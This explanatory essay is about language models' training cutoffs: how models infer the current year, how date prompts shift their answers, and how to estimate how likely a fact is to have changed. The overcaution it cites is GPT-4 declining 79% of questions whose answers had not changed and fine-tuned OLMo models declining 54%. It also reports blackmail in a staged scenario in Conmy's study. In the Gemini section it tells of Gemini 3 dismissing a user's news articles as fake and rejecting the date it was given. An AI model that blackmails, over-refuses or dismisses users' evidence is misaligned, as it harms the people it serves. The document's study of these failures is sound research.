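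Hendry and Mizon prove that having less information makes predictions less precise but doesn't bias them, as long as the distribution stays the same. If a war changes the distribution, a forecaster who misses the news will still average over the old one, and their predictions can be badly biased.

People also change their behavior when the rules change. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Lucas argued that the equations in economic models describe decisions people made under particular policies. A new policy gives people reason to decide differently, so the equations change with the policy they are supposed to evaluate.

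The main example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for high inflation to go with low unemployment and high output. Lucas imagines sellers who see the price in their own market but can't tell whether it is rising because their product is in demand or because all prices are rising. They produce more when inflation is higher than they expected:

output above normal = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

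Suppose that a is 0.5 and that people have long expected 2% inflation. Past data will suggest that 6% inflation raises output 2% above normal. But if the government aims for 6% permanently, people come to expect it, the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero, and the extra output disappears. The relation in the data was real, but it depended on expectations that the policy changed.

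Lucas wrote that his conclusion is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, and he did not offer it as a general explanation of failed forecasts. Hendry goes further, arguing that changed reactions to policy do not themselves make forecasts fail, since changes in slopes are hard even to detect. He allows that they may do so indirectly, by moving an average. This happens in the Phillips curve example, where the sellers' response, a, stays at 0.5 and the shift comes from the expected inflation rate. The two arguments are therefore compatible. Lucas explains one way a location shift can arise, and Clements and Hendry explain why it damages forecasts so much.

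### How well the comparison fits language models

None of this theory was written with language models in mind, but the parts line up fairly well:

| Economic forecasting | Language model |
|---|---|
| Estimated coefficients | Weights |
| End of the data sample | Training cutoff |
| Latest observations | The prompt, including any retrieved documents |
| Location shift | A lasting change in the correct answer |
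| Forecast several periods ahead | Answer given months or years after the cutoff |

The comparison with language models is an analogy. The proofs apply to equations with averages and slopes, and a language model has no single coefficient that stores, say, the name of the current president. The reasoning about expectations carries over most safely, since it needs only a probability distribution learned in one period and applied in another.

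The best evidence that text behaves in this way comes from Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They took three large collections of web text, all beginning in 2013, and trained a separate small model on each year's text. They then tested every model on every year. To allow for some years being harder to predict than others, they computed

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

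where L(s, t) measures how badly a model trained on year s predicts text from year t. The excess loss grew smoothly as the years moved apart. It was also larger when a model trained on older text met newer text than the other way round, and that is the direction in which people actually use models.

Part of the change in the text came from how it was collected. In 2017, for instance, Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. The smooth growth also looks more like gradual drift than a sudden break, and Clements and Hendry concede that drift fits their assumptions less well. Both descriptions may be true at different scales, because individual facts change abruptly on different dates and an average over thousands of them would look smooth.

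The change is sharper when models predict events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts of events before and after each model's cutoff. For the earlier events, the researchers asked the models to set aside what they knew about the outcome. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 after its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 after its January 2025 cutoff. Early forecasts by people on the prediction site Metaculus scored almost the same on both sets of questions (0.232 and 0.243), so the later questions were not much harder.

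The cutoff works much like the end of a sample. Before their cutoffs, the models were partly recalling the answers, despite the instruction, and afterwards they had to forecast, so the jump isn't forecast failure as Clements and Hendry define it. The models' average score on the later questions was 0.24, about the same as the human forecasters'. The result shows that performance before the cutoff is a poor guide to performance after it, and this would be true even if the world had not changed.

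Pęzik and colleagues found that some models' knowledge fades in steps, so those models don't have one clear end of sample. Old text can also outweigh new text in the training data, as the stale copies of Wikipedia showed. Clements and Hendry usually assume that the forecaster has already dealt with any shifts inside the sample, but that is often false for a language model. If nine-tenths of the text about a subject predates a change, the model may still be more likely to give the old answer, even though the change came before the cutoff.

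An economist fits a model to predict the next quarter from earlier ones, while a language model learns to predict the next word of documents from many years mixed together. *FOReCAst* (2025), a test of models' forecasting ability, points out that this training does not generally reward predicting future developments. It found that models were not clearly better at predicting events soon after their cutoff than events much later. This seems to conflict with the smooth decline that Thomas and colleagues measured, but they tested how well models predict the wording of web pages, which is a different skill from predicting an election. The models in *FOReCAst* were also old, some as old as GPT-2.

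### Where the comparison breaks down

A numerical forecast can be a compromise between old and new data, such as 3.5 when the old average was 2 and the new one is 5. Many facts have no intermediate value, such as whether the president is Barack Obama or Donald Trump. A model can then compromise only in its probabilities, for example by giving the old name 60% and the new one 40%. If it writes the likelier name, the user sees the old answer with no sign that it was uncertain. New information in the prompt might likewise not change the answer until there is enough of it to make the new name likelier.

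Clements and Hendry note that whether a break occurs depends on the model as much as on the world. An equation that includes the cause of a change does not break when the change comes. For example, a money-supply equation with the right interest rate would have kept working. Similarly, a dated fact such as "Barack Obama took office in January 2009" will always be true, even though "the president is Barack Obama" stopped being true in January 2017. A language model that stored its facts with dates would have less to unlearn, though it would still need the present date to use them.

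The time scales differ too. The economists' standard case is a forecast one quarter ahead, made with the latest figures. A language model without search receives no data after its cutoff, and people may use it for two years. In the worked example, the longer gap raises the error from 1.5 toward 3. Putting recent documents in the prompt resembles moving the forecast origin (the date of the last available data) closer to the present. The example suggests that this would reduce the error but not remove it, because the forecast would still move toward the old average. Gemini 3's refusal to believe Karpathy's news articles looks like an extreme case of this, but the cause may be different. An outdated web page in the prompt would do the same harm as a wrong figure for the latest quarter.

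Lucas's argument also has a counterpart for language models, although this is an inference that none of these studies tested. If someone pastes a new tax law into the prompt, the model has the new rule, but its information about how people save, invest and avoid tax still comes from text written under the old law.

The greatest difference is feedback. The forecaster in the example sees an error of about 1.5, then another, then a third in the same direction. Even if she has no idea what has changed, she can infer from the run of errors that something has, and most of the economists' remedies start from that run. A language model with fixed weights doesn't get this feedback. It may give the same outdated answer to thousands of people, and if one of them corrects it, the correction normally stays in that conversation. The developer could collect the corrections and add a note to the system prompt,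 but the model can't do this itself.

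## Do models know what year it is?

A language model gets no feedback on its errors, so the date is its main clue that its knowledge may be old. Many assistants can repeat a date in their input, and without one they tend to name a year near the end of their training data. But van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that a model can state one year and write as though it were another. They devised separate tests for the year a model states and the year its writing implies.

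### The year implied by verb tense

Someone writing in 2026 would put "In 1960 there was" but "In 2040 there will be", so the point at which the verbs change shows roughly when the person is writing. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and recorded the probabilities of the next word. The year implied by the model's tense is the first year y for which

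P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

They call it the associative current year. Present and future tense count together because a present-tense verb can describe a future event, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every model, these five verbs took up over 90% of the probability on average, so other words hardly affect the result. Other sentences gave similar results, including some with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

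The researchers ran the test on 13 base models, which have gone through pre-training but not post-training. The implied year matched the year of the training cutoff for four models, was off by one year for seven models, and was off by two years for the other two. The average error was about 10 months. All but one of the wrong years were too early, as expected if the training data contains little text about the final months before the cutoff. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, and more than half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, for which the test gave January 2029. The other twelve were off by less than five months on average.

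On the same 13 models, the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed the cutoff by 2.7 years. The method measures how current a model's knowledge of Wikipedia is, not when its training data ends, so this miss doesn't make it a worse method. For RedPajama, the tense test gave 2021, about two years later than the perplexity method did. The tense test works well for estimating an undisclosed cutoff but poorly for judging how current a model's knowledge is.

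The implied year comes from the training text. OLMo2's developer, Ai2, has published the model's training data, so the researchers could count how often each year appeared with each tense. Pre-training had two stages, the first on a broad collection of web text and the second on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Depending on how strictly the researchers matched phrases, the counts implied 2017 or 2020 for the first stage and 2023 or 2024 for the second. The years implied by the two OLMo2 models also became later, moving from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second. Post-training barely changed them.

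To see how the model chooses the tense, van Adrichem and colleagues recorded OLMo2-7B's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it read one year, then inserted part of them as it read another. Changing the activations along a single direction at the year's last token was enough to switch the tense. In the early layers, activations from a number in an arithmetic problem, such as 1789 in a sum, worked about as well as those from a real year. This suggests that the model looks up which tense goes with a number, much as it looks up a fact about a person, without needing to compare the year with a stored idea of the present.

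The same models did far worse when tested on facts. The researchers asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, and worded each question three ways. The base OLMo2 models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time. Fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the questions, and the answers they did give were closer to the cutoff. In another test, the prompt named an event but no year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models still preferred the past tense, even for events years after their cutoff. In these small models, with about one and seven billion weights, choosing the right tense clearly didn't mean recalling up-to-date facts.

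### The year a model states

The second test uses ten prompts that ask for the year, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Van Adrichem and colleagues call the average answer the declarative current year. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B's answers varied widely, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, and the average probability it gave its answer rose from 6% to 60%. The most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples was also 2023. Later stages of post-training hardly changed the answer.

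Fine-tuning might have taught the model the year or only to answer consistently, so the researchers fine-tuned the base model again on altered examples. First they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which removed all the years and left 76% of the data. The resulting model answered 2021 every time, so it had learned to be consistent without seeing a date. Then they trained eight models on examples in which every year was shifted by a fixed amount. With a shift of 200 years, the model answered 2223, and all eight models followed the shift to within a year. The fine-tuning examples therefore largely determine the year a model gives.

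This may help explain why models report cutoffs that are too early. If a developer reuses examples written for an older model, the new model could learn the old dates along with the style, although nobody has tested this on the commercial models concerned. Pęzik and colleagues add that a model that states too early a cutoff may still invent details about events long after its real one, so the stated date doesn't reliably limit its other answers.

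More recent models also disagree about the year when nobody tells them. In 2026, the AI company Opper ran an informal poll, *What year is it today*, in which models could see one another's answers and reconsider. GPT-5.5 answered 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 2025, and three others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 2024. Claude objected that two of the models answering 2024 had mistaken their training cutoff for the present, but it stayed with 2025, which was also wrong.

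### Telling a model a different year

Developers can put the date in the system prompt, so whether a model uses a date it is given matters more than whether it can guess one. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave versions of OLMo2-1B the system prompt "The current year is [target]" for each year from 1900 to 2250. An ordinary fine-tuned version stated the target year in 50.7% of cases, and a version whose fine-tuning examples had included a year in the system prompt did so in 94.6%. But the year implied by that second version's verbs matched the target in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

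They also tried changing the weights, both through the fine-tuning on shifted years described above and through weight editing, which directly alters a small part of the model to replace one association with another. They separately edited the stated year and the link between years and tenses. Each cell below gives the stated year first and the year implied by tense second.

| Target year | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of stated year | Edit of tense |
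|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

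No method reliably changed both the year implied by the model's tense and the year it stated when asked. Editing the tense brought the implied year to within six years of all eight targets, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023. This fits the results of disabling parts of OLMo2-7B. The tense depended mainly on the computations at the year itself, whereas the parts that mattered for the stated year varied with the wording of the question.

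Fine-tuning looks somewhat better than its score of one exact match in eight suggests. It moved the year implied by the model's tense to 2040 and 2050 when the targets were 2041 and 2058, but left it at 2020 for all four past targets. A model in use needs to move its sense of the year forward. The pre-training data probably contains too many sentences that put 2008 in the past for fine-tuning to outweigh, and far fewer about 2041. Even so, the fit was poor for 2041. On a measure of how well the tense probabilities match the target, where 0 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 1.24 and the edited one 0.02.

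Larger models did not reliably do better. The researchers repeated the system-prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each family's three largest models matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
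| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model got the tense right for over half the years, so OLMo2-1B's 1.7% is not typical of all models. In Gemma 3 4B, unlike in most models, the tense followed the prompt more often than the stated year did. Still, a model that always states the date correctly may not write as if it were that date.

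It is hard to say how much this matters in ordinary use. Most of the 351 targets are years nobody would put in a system prompt, such as 1907 or 2200, and a miss by one year counts as a failure. A deployed model usually has to move forward by a year or two. The closest case to that is the target of 2029. The system prompt did bring the tense to 2029, but the results for 2041 and 2058 were so erratic that this may have been luck.

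The test also covers only one word after a very short phrase. It doesn't show whether the implied year affects a model's answers about presidents or medicines, or whether a model that reasons in writing first can correct for it. A model with the date December 2026 in its prompt might still describe that summer's football World Cup as upcoming. A developer who checks only that the model can state the date would miss such errors.

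### Why Gemini doubted that it was 2026

Gemini 3 had been given the date when it accused Karpathy of faking the news, but it didn't accept that date. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a June 2026 post on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigates where this disbelief comes from. The team wrote 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. A second language model then flagged every response in which Gemini doubted, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

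The team already had reason to suspect fine-tuning. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the team had compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions trained only with pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. They scored very similarly on a range of safety tests, so reinforcement learning had apparently changed little. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

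To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in Ai2's series. They repeated this with the same starting model and prompts, changing only which model had written the example answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, the fine-tuned model doubted the date, though less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. It did not doubt the date when trained on Olmo 3's original answers, which came from two other companies' models, or on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The example answers must therefore have caused the difference.

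Not all of the answers mattered equally. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date, and the team experimented with these separately:

| Answers to the 734 date-related prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Did the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes, about as much as before |

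About 7% of the examples were therefore enough to produce the behavior. Replacing the answers in those examples prevented it, but deleting the examples barely reduced it. The team thinks disbelief about dates fits the general character of Gemini's other answers, so a new model trained on them without any examples of how to treat a date will respond in keeping with that character. On this view, Olmo's answers prevent the disbelief because they are examples of a different way to treat dates. The team says it doesn't know which features of the remaining answers produce the behavior.

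Other researchers have had similar trouble with deletion. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 and tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such phrases, yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible didn't make the habit less common. Of the seven behaviors they studied, only refusals clearly responded to deletion. Replacement doesn't always work either. When they stripped all bold type from the examples, the model used bold as often as before, perhaps because it had already learned to in pre-training.

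The date result still needs confirmation. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, showed 64 documents dated 2026 to each of eleven Google models, and the grader flagged none of the 704 responses. The eleven included Gemini 3 Flash, the model in which Google DeepMind had found the disbelief, so the test may have been too weak. Finding nothing in 64 tries is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. Conmy did reproduce the contrast between deleting and replacing for another behavior, blackmail in a staged scenario. Deleting the role-play examples left the blackmail rate at 26%, while replacing their answers cut it to 9%.

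Models from other companies may show the same disbelief. A reader of Google DeepMind's post briefly tested two Gemma models and one Qwen model and found it in all three, with only slightly more in Gemma. That conflicts with Conmy's results for Gemma, and neither test was large.

If the finding holds up, developers should add good examples instead of only removing bad ones. They could show the model documents from after its training cutoff, with answers that treat the dates as ordinary. Olmo's answers may have done something like this by accident. But the example answers shouldn't accept every date, because some documents are fictional or misdated.

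### Which December?

People who mention a month without a year usually mean the most recent one or the next. The post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, on the forum LessWrong, describes asking GPT-4.1 that question with no system prompt and requesting a one-word answer. The model answered "Yes". It also answered that mammoths were still alive in December and that the Black population of Alabama was "Enslaved" in June. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was even less likely to answer as a person would, but it more often replied with something like "Unclear" or "Year?"

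GPT-4.1 doesn't need today's date to answer the Obama question correctly, because the answer is no for any December since 2017. Its training data ran well past that, so being a year or two behind can't explain the error. The model seems not to connect "December" with the present at all.

The post suggests that undated training text is the cause. When someone on Reddit writes "in June", other users can tell which June from the date of the comment, but a model may see the text without that date. The post notes that this doesn't explain why the older GPT-4o more often answered as a person would. A second possibility is that newer models have had more training that rewards guessing.

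One reader proposed that a history question with a one-word answer looks like an exam question, so the model guesses which exam it came from. Some results fit this well. GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100% when asked whether the rulers of Germany on 7 December were Nazis, but only 20% when asked about 12 December. Pearl Harbor was attacked on 7 December 1941, so the model probably associated that date with the war. GPT-5, however, gave about 50% for both dates.

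Other readers defended the models, arguing that a question about Obama in December sounds like a trick and that the one-word limit prevents the model from asking which year is meant. One person had also taken the title to refer to December 2016, Obama's last full month in office. But the one-word limit can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-4.1 was allowed a full sentence for the Alabama question, it wrote that in June, during the era of segregation, Black people faced discrimination, as if the user had asked about the 1950s.

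Several readers could not get the same results in Claude's app. The app's system prompt includes the date, and there Claude Sonnet 4 took "June" to mean June 2025 and noted that this was after its cutoff. The prompt also contains much else that could explain the difference, but the result suggests that supplying the date fixes this problem. The test was informal, and newer models have replaced the ones in it. Software that calls a model without giving the date could still run into the same ambiguity.

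### Using the date correctly

Even with the right date, a model can make mistakes in simple calendar arithmetic. In January 2026, the news site Futurism reported how models responded when asked whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first said it was not, then correctly gave the date as 15 January 2026, worked out that next year would be 2027, and reversed its answer. The model had the information it needed from the start, but reached the right answer only after writing out the steps.

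Models can also misjudge time within a single conversation. If a user asks an agent for a company's share price and founding date in the morning and asks again in the evening, the agent should look up the price again but can reuse the founding date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which time passes between messages. The models often failed to account for that time, with some relying on outdated results and others repeating unnecessary searches. These gaps are much shorter than the time since the training cutoff, but the judgment is similar, because the agent has to consider both how much time has passed and how quickly the information changes.

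### Dates that affect unrelated answers

A date in the system prompt can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. Many open models come with a template that automatically inserts the current date, so the same question produces a slightly different input each day. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six models the same questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and changed only the date. They removed all randomness from the models' output, so any difference between answers had to come from the date.

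Changing the date from one ordinary day to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Total scores changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because gains and losses mostly canceled out. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3% of answers, about as many as a routine change in how many questions the computer processes at once.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics. Two dates picked at random would normally differ by much less. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025, and its accuracy on hard science questions varied by up to 4 points.

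The models weren't using the dates as information. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no dates that consistently helped or hurt. A date that raised one model's score above its yearly average raised another's only about half the time, as chance would predict. Rewording the system prompt changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy about as much as changing the date did.

It is hard to test whether a date helps a model recognize outdated knowledge. If a model answers a few more questions correctly when the prompt gives today's date, the extra text alone could have caused the improvement. Researchers can check by changing the date by a day or two in either direction. If the improvement persists, it is more likely to be real.

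## How can a model estimate the date and how much has changed?

A model that isn't told the date can still work out roughly what it is. Developers take months to release a model after its training data ends, and people then use it for a year or more. The model can add these intervals to its training cutoff to estimate the date, then use the time elapsed to judge roughly how likely a particular fact is to have changed. The date estimate relies on typical intervals, not experiments, but researchers have spent several years measuring how long facts last.

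### From the cutoff to the present

The starting point is the apparent cutoff, where the model's knowledge seems to run out. Suppose this is the end of October 2025. Training data contains little about its own final months, so the real cutoff is probably later, say the end of January 2026. A release lag of four months brings the date to the end of May. If people then use the model evenly for 12 months, the average use comes six months after release, so

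average time since cutoff = 4 + 12/2 = 10 months

and the best single guess is the end of November 2026. The possible dates run from June 2026 to May 2027, which makes the year 2026 with a probability of 7/12, or 58%, and 2027 otherwise. October 2025, the date the model would give if it took the end of its knowledge for the present, is not even in the range.

The average time since the training cutoff depends on when people use the model. If use declines steadily to zero over the 12 months, the average falls to eight months, and if people use the model evenly for two years, it rises to 16. The lag between cutoff and release can also be much longer than four months, as it was for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But no plausible assumptions bring the average close to zero. The main exception is the developer's own testing before release.

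The correction for thin recent coverage is the hardest number to choose. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured where models' knowledge of American inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions ends. They offered each model a few candidate values for a given month and found the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed well above chance. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, the same as its stated cutoff, so it would need no correction. For Llama 3.3 70B it was the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. But the model still claimed to know figures for dates up to early 2023, so its claims were a better guide to the cutoff than its answers.

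The gap was zero in one model and two and a half years in another, so no standard correction would work for both, though other subjects may give other results. Van Adrichem and colleagues quote a report that Google's image model Nano Banana treated December 2024 as the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. A developer can avoid the problem by stating the cutoff in the system prompt, even if the software that calls the model can't supply today's date.

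### Clues in the input

Files and software often carry dates. If a folder contains a file saved at the start of September 2026, the present can't be earlier than that unless a clock was wrong. In the example, this rules out June to August and moves the average estimate from the end of November to mid-January 2027. The true date is probably closer to September than this average, since people mostly work with recent files. The newest of a hundred files is a better guide than a single file.

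A model can also use software version numbers to estimate the date. If a library's maintainers publish a release every three months, and the user's version is four releases newer than the last one the model knows, at least a year has probably passed since that last one came out. An old version is much weaker evidence of the date, because many people don't update their software.

*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically* (Steve Phelps, May 2026) contains four transcripts of models reasoning from such clues. Phelps told GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, one on the web and one in a coding tool, to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after their training cutoff. The web copy of Claude read the release date of Claude Haiku 4.5 from the digits 20251001 in that model's identifier. The coding copy saw that the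 user's computer ran version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, remembered versions around 6.13, and inferred that Linux had reached a new major version. It had only medium confidence in this because the number might have come from a customized system.

Both copies also reasoned from their own name. Neither had read about Opus 4.7 in training, so a prompt containing that name must have been written after the cutoff. A public product name also suggests that the model has been released, which adds the release lag to the estimate.

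All four prompts included the date, so the transcripts don't show that a model can work out the date on its own. Phelps also notes that he has no direct evidence that the models described their hidden prompts accurately. But the coding copy subtracted its January 2026 cutoff from the date and concluded that about four months had passed. The web copy accepted the date with some doubt, because it might have been in a test with "a fabricated date and product list".

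### From elapsed time to the chance of change

The simplest way to turn elapsed time into a probability is to assume that a fact is equally likely to change in every month. If it lasts for an average duration d, the chance that it has changed after a time t is

P = 1 − exp(−t / d)

The table applies this to a gap of 11 months, as when someone uses Claude Fable 5 in December 2026, and to a gap of two years. The durations are illustrative, not measured.

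| Fact | Average duration | Changed after 11 months | Changed after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version of a software library | 3 months | 97% | over 99% |
| Coach of a sports team | 1.5 years | 46% | 74% |
| Holder of a political office | 4 years | 20% | 39% |
| Capital city of a country | 200 years | 0.5% | 1% |

A rough date is good enough for this calculation. If the time since cutoff could be anything from 4 to 16 months, the chance of a new coach ranges from 20% to 59% and averages 42%. Using the midpoint of 10 months gives 43%. Assuming that no time has passed gives 0%, which is much less accurate.

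A model should measure the gap from its effective cutoff for the subject, not from its training cutoff. If its knowledge of an office is a year old at the training cutoff, the gap grows from 11 months to 23, and the chance of a new holder rises from 20% to 38%. Answers that combine several facts are more likely to contain an outdated one. With a gap of 11 months, a list of five such officeholders has a 68% chance of including at least one outdated name, if the offices change hands independently.

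### Elections, reforms and other irregular changes

Many facts change on a schedule. A US president inaugurated in January 2025 will normally serve until January 2029, so the chance of a new president between January and December 2026 is much lower than 20%. But the 11 months after a model's October 2028 cutoff would include an inauguration, and if the president could not run again, a change would be almost certain.

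A better formula handles scheduled changes separately:

P = 1 − (1 − q) × exp(−t / d)

Here q is the chance that a scheduled event replaces the officeholder, and d is now the average time between unscheduled changes, such as deaths and resignations. Suppose d is 20 years. With no election in the 11 months, P is about 5%. With an election that the incumbent has a 40% chance of losing, P is 43%. The simple formula wrongly gives 20% in both cases.

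The rate of change can also vary. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example of which country leads the Olympic medal table. The answer can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same for years. The paper classes 1,121 of its 4,031 questions as having a rate that depends on circumstances. *Chronocept* (2025) replaces the constant rate with a skewed curve, defined by its position, width and asymmetry, that describes how long a statement stays valid.

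In a fast-moving field, past durations overestimate how long a fact will stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, point out that the world's tallest building changes more often as technology advances. Even facts that look permanent can change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sorts questions by whether their answers change, and usually treats a fact as established if it has held for 20 to 30 years. But it notes that the record for the largest known star changed quite recently.

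An unexpected event can overturn many slow-changing facts at once. In 2025 Vietnam redrew its administrative map, so addresses that had been right for years became outdated together. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on the reform. When asked about units that had been merged into larger ones, with no date in the prompt, 12 of the models gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time. Many of them had information about the reform and could give the new answer when the question named it. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, gave only the old answer 6% to 70% of the time. Adding a date after the reform to the system prompt lowered their range to 0% to 38%.

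A model could not have predicted the reform from the average time that district boundaries last. But once it learns of one merger, it should greatly raise its estimate of the probability that each other district in the country has changed too. A formula applied to each fact separately can't make that update.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

The formula is only as accurate as the duration put into it. Zhang and Choi trained small language models to predict durations, using dated facts from a knowledge base and phrases in news articles such as "a new 12 month contract". On facts behind real search queries, the models came within three years of the true duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for guessing the average duration every time.

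They then used the predictions to lower a question-answering system's confidence:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(the fact lasts longer than the time since training)

If facts change at a constant rate, the last factor is exp(−t/d), so this is the same calculation as above. The test had 322 questions. The systems had learned answers from 2018, and 157 of those had changed by 2021. For T5, an early language model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.265 to 0.131.

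Much of that improvement came from lowering confidence in every answer. When Zhang and Choi reduced confidence by the same total amount but spread the reduction equally over all the answers, the gap still fell to 0.180. Adjusting each answer separately also made T5's confidence no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This adjustment helped slightly with a second system, which searched an old copy of Wikipedia.

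The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the questions. It had learned to decline when its knowledge might be too old. It declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. It evidently accounted for the passage of time, but made little use of the difference between facts that change often and facts that rarely do.

*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models treat changeable facts differently from permanent ones without special training. In six models, it consistently found differences in confidence and in how the models represented the two kinds of fact internally. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reused the *MuLan* questions and found that Llama 2 Chat answered 56% correctly when the answer was permanent and 39% when it could change. It also criticized another dataset, DynamicQA, for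 measuring how changeable a fact is by the number of edits to a Wikipedia article. People edit articles for many reasons, and the dataset classed some films' directors as changeable.

More recently, Piryani and colleagues asked six open models directly how soon the answer to each question would change, using 12 classes from "within an hour" to "never". Gemma 3 27B did best, with 52% accuracy when given a few examples in its prompt. Counting neighboring classes as correct raised this to 79%.

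Being off by even one class can change the estimate a lot. After 11 months, a fact that lasts three years on average has a 26% chance of having changed, while one that lasts a year has a 60% chance. The true accuracy is also uncertain, because another model, Llama 3.3 70B, supplied the labels. When six graduate students checked 240 questions, their majority choice matched the label 76% of the time. The study didn't test the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

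Gemma was much worse at adjusting to circumstances. For questions with a variable rate, the researchers wrote two contexts that called for different classes, such as during the Olympics and between them. Gemma chose the right class more than 45% of the time in each context, but was right in both only 15% of the time.

Old test questions give a rough check on real rates of change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the time-sensitive questions from five popular datasets and looked up the answers again in July 2025. The last column below shows the average duration that would produce the measured share under the constant-rate formula.

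| Dataset | Released | Answers outdated by July 2025 | Implied average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 17 years |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 6 years |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 22 years |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 7 years |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 6 years |

These durations are very approximate. Some answers were already old when the datasets came out, and about one in ten of the looked-up answers was wrong. The durations also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Zhang and Choi's questions came from Natural Questions too, but 49% of their answers changed in three years, which implies an average duration of about four and a half years instead of 22. A rate measured on one set of questions can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when both come from the same source.

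### How accuracy falls over time

If a model knows changeable and permanent facts equally well, its accuracy should fall in proportion to the share of facts that have changed. In Zhang and Choi's test, 51% of the 2018 answers were still correct in 2021. T5 scored 36.0% when graded against the 2018 answers, so it should have scored about 18.4% against the 2021 answers, and it actually scored 17.4%. Short-lived facts go out of date first, so accuracy on a mixture of facts should drop quickly at the start and more slowly later.

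Researchers had observed that language models do worse on newer text before anyone tried to predict the decline. In 2021 Lazaridou and colleagues found that Transformer-XL, an early language model, got worse at predicting text the longer after its training period the text was written. A bigger model did not solve the problem, according to the literature review in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) called the decline after the cutoff "temporal degeneration" and measured it with questions from a forecasting site.

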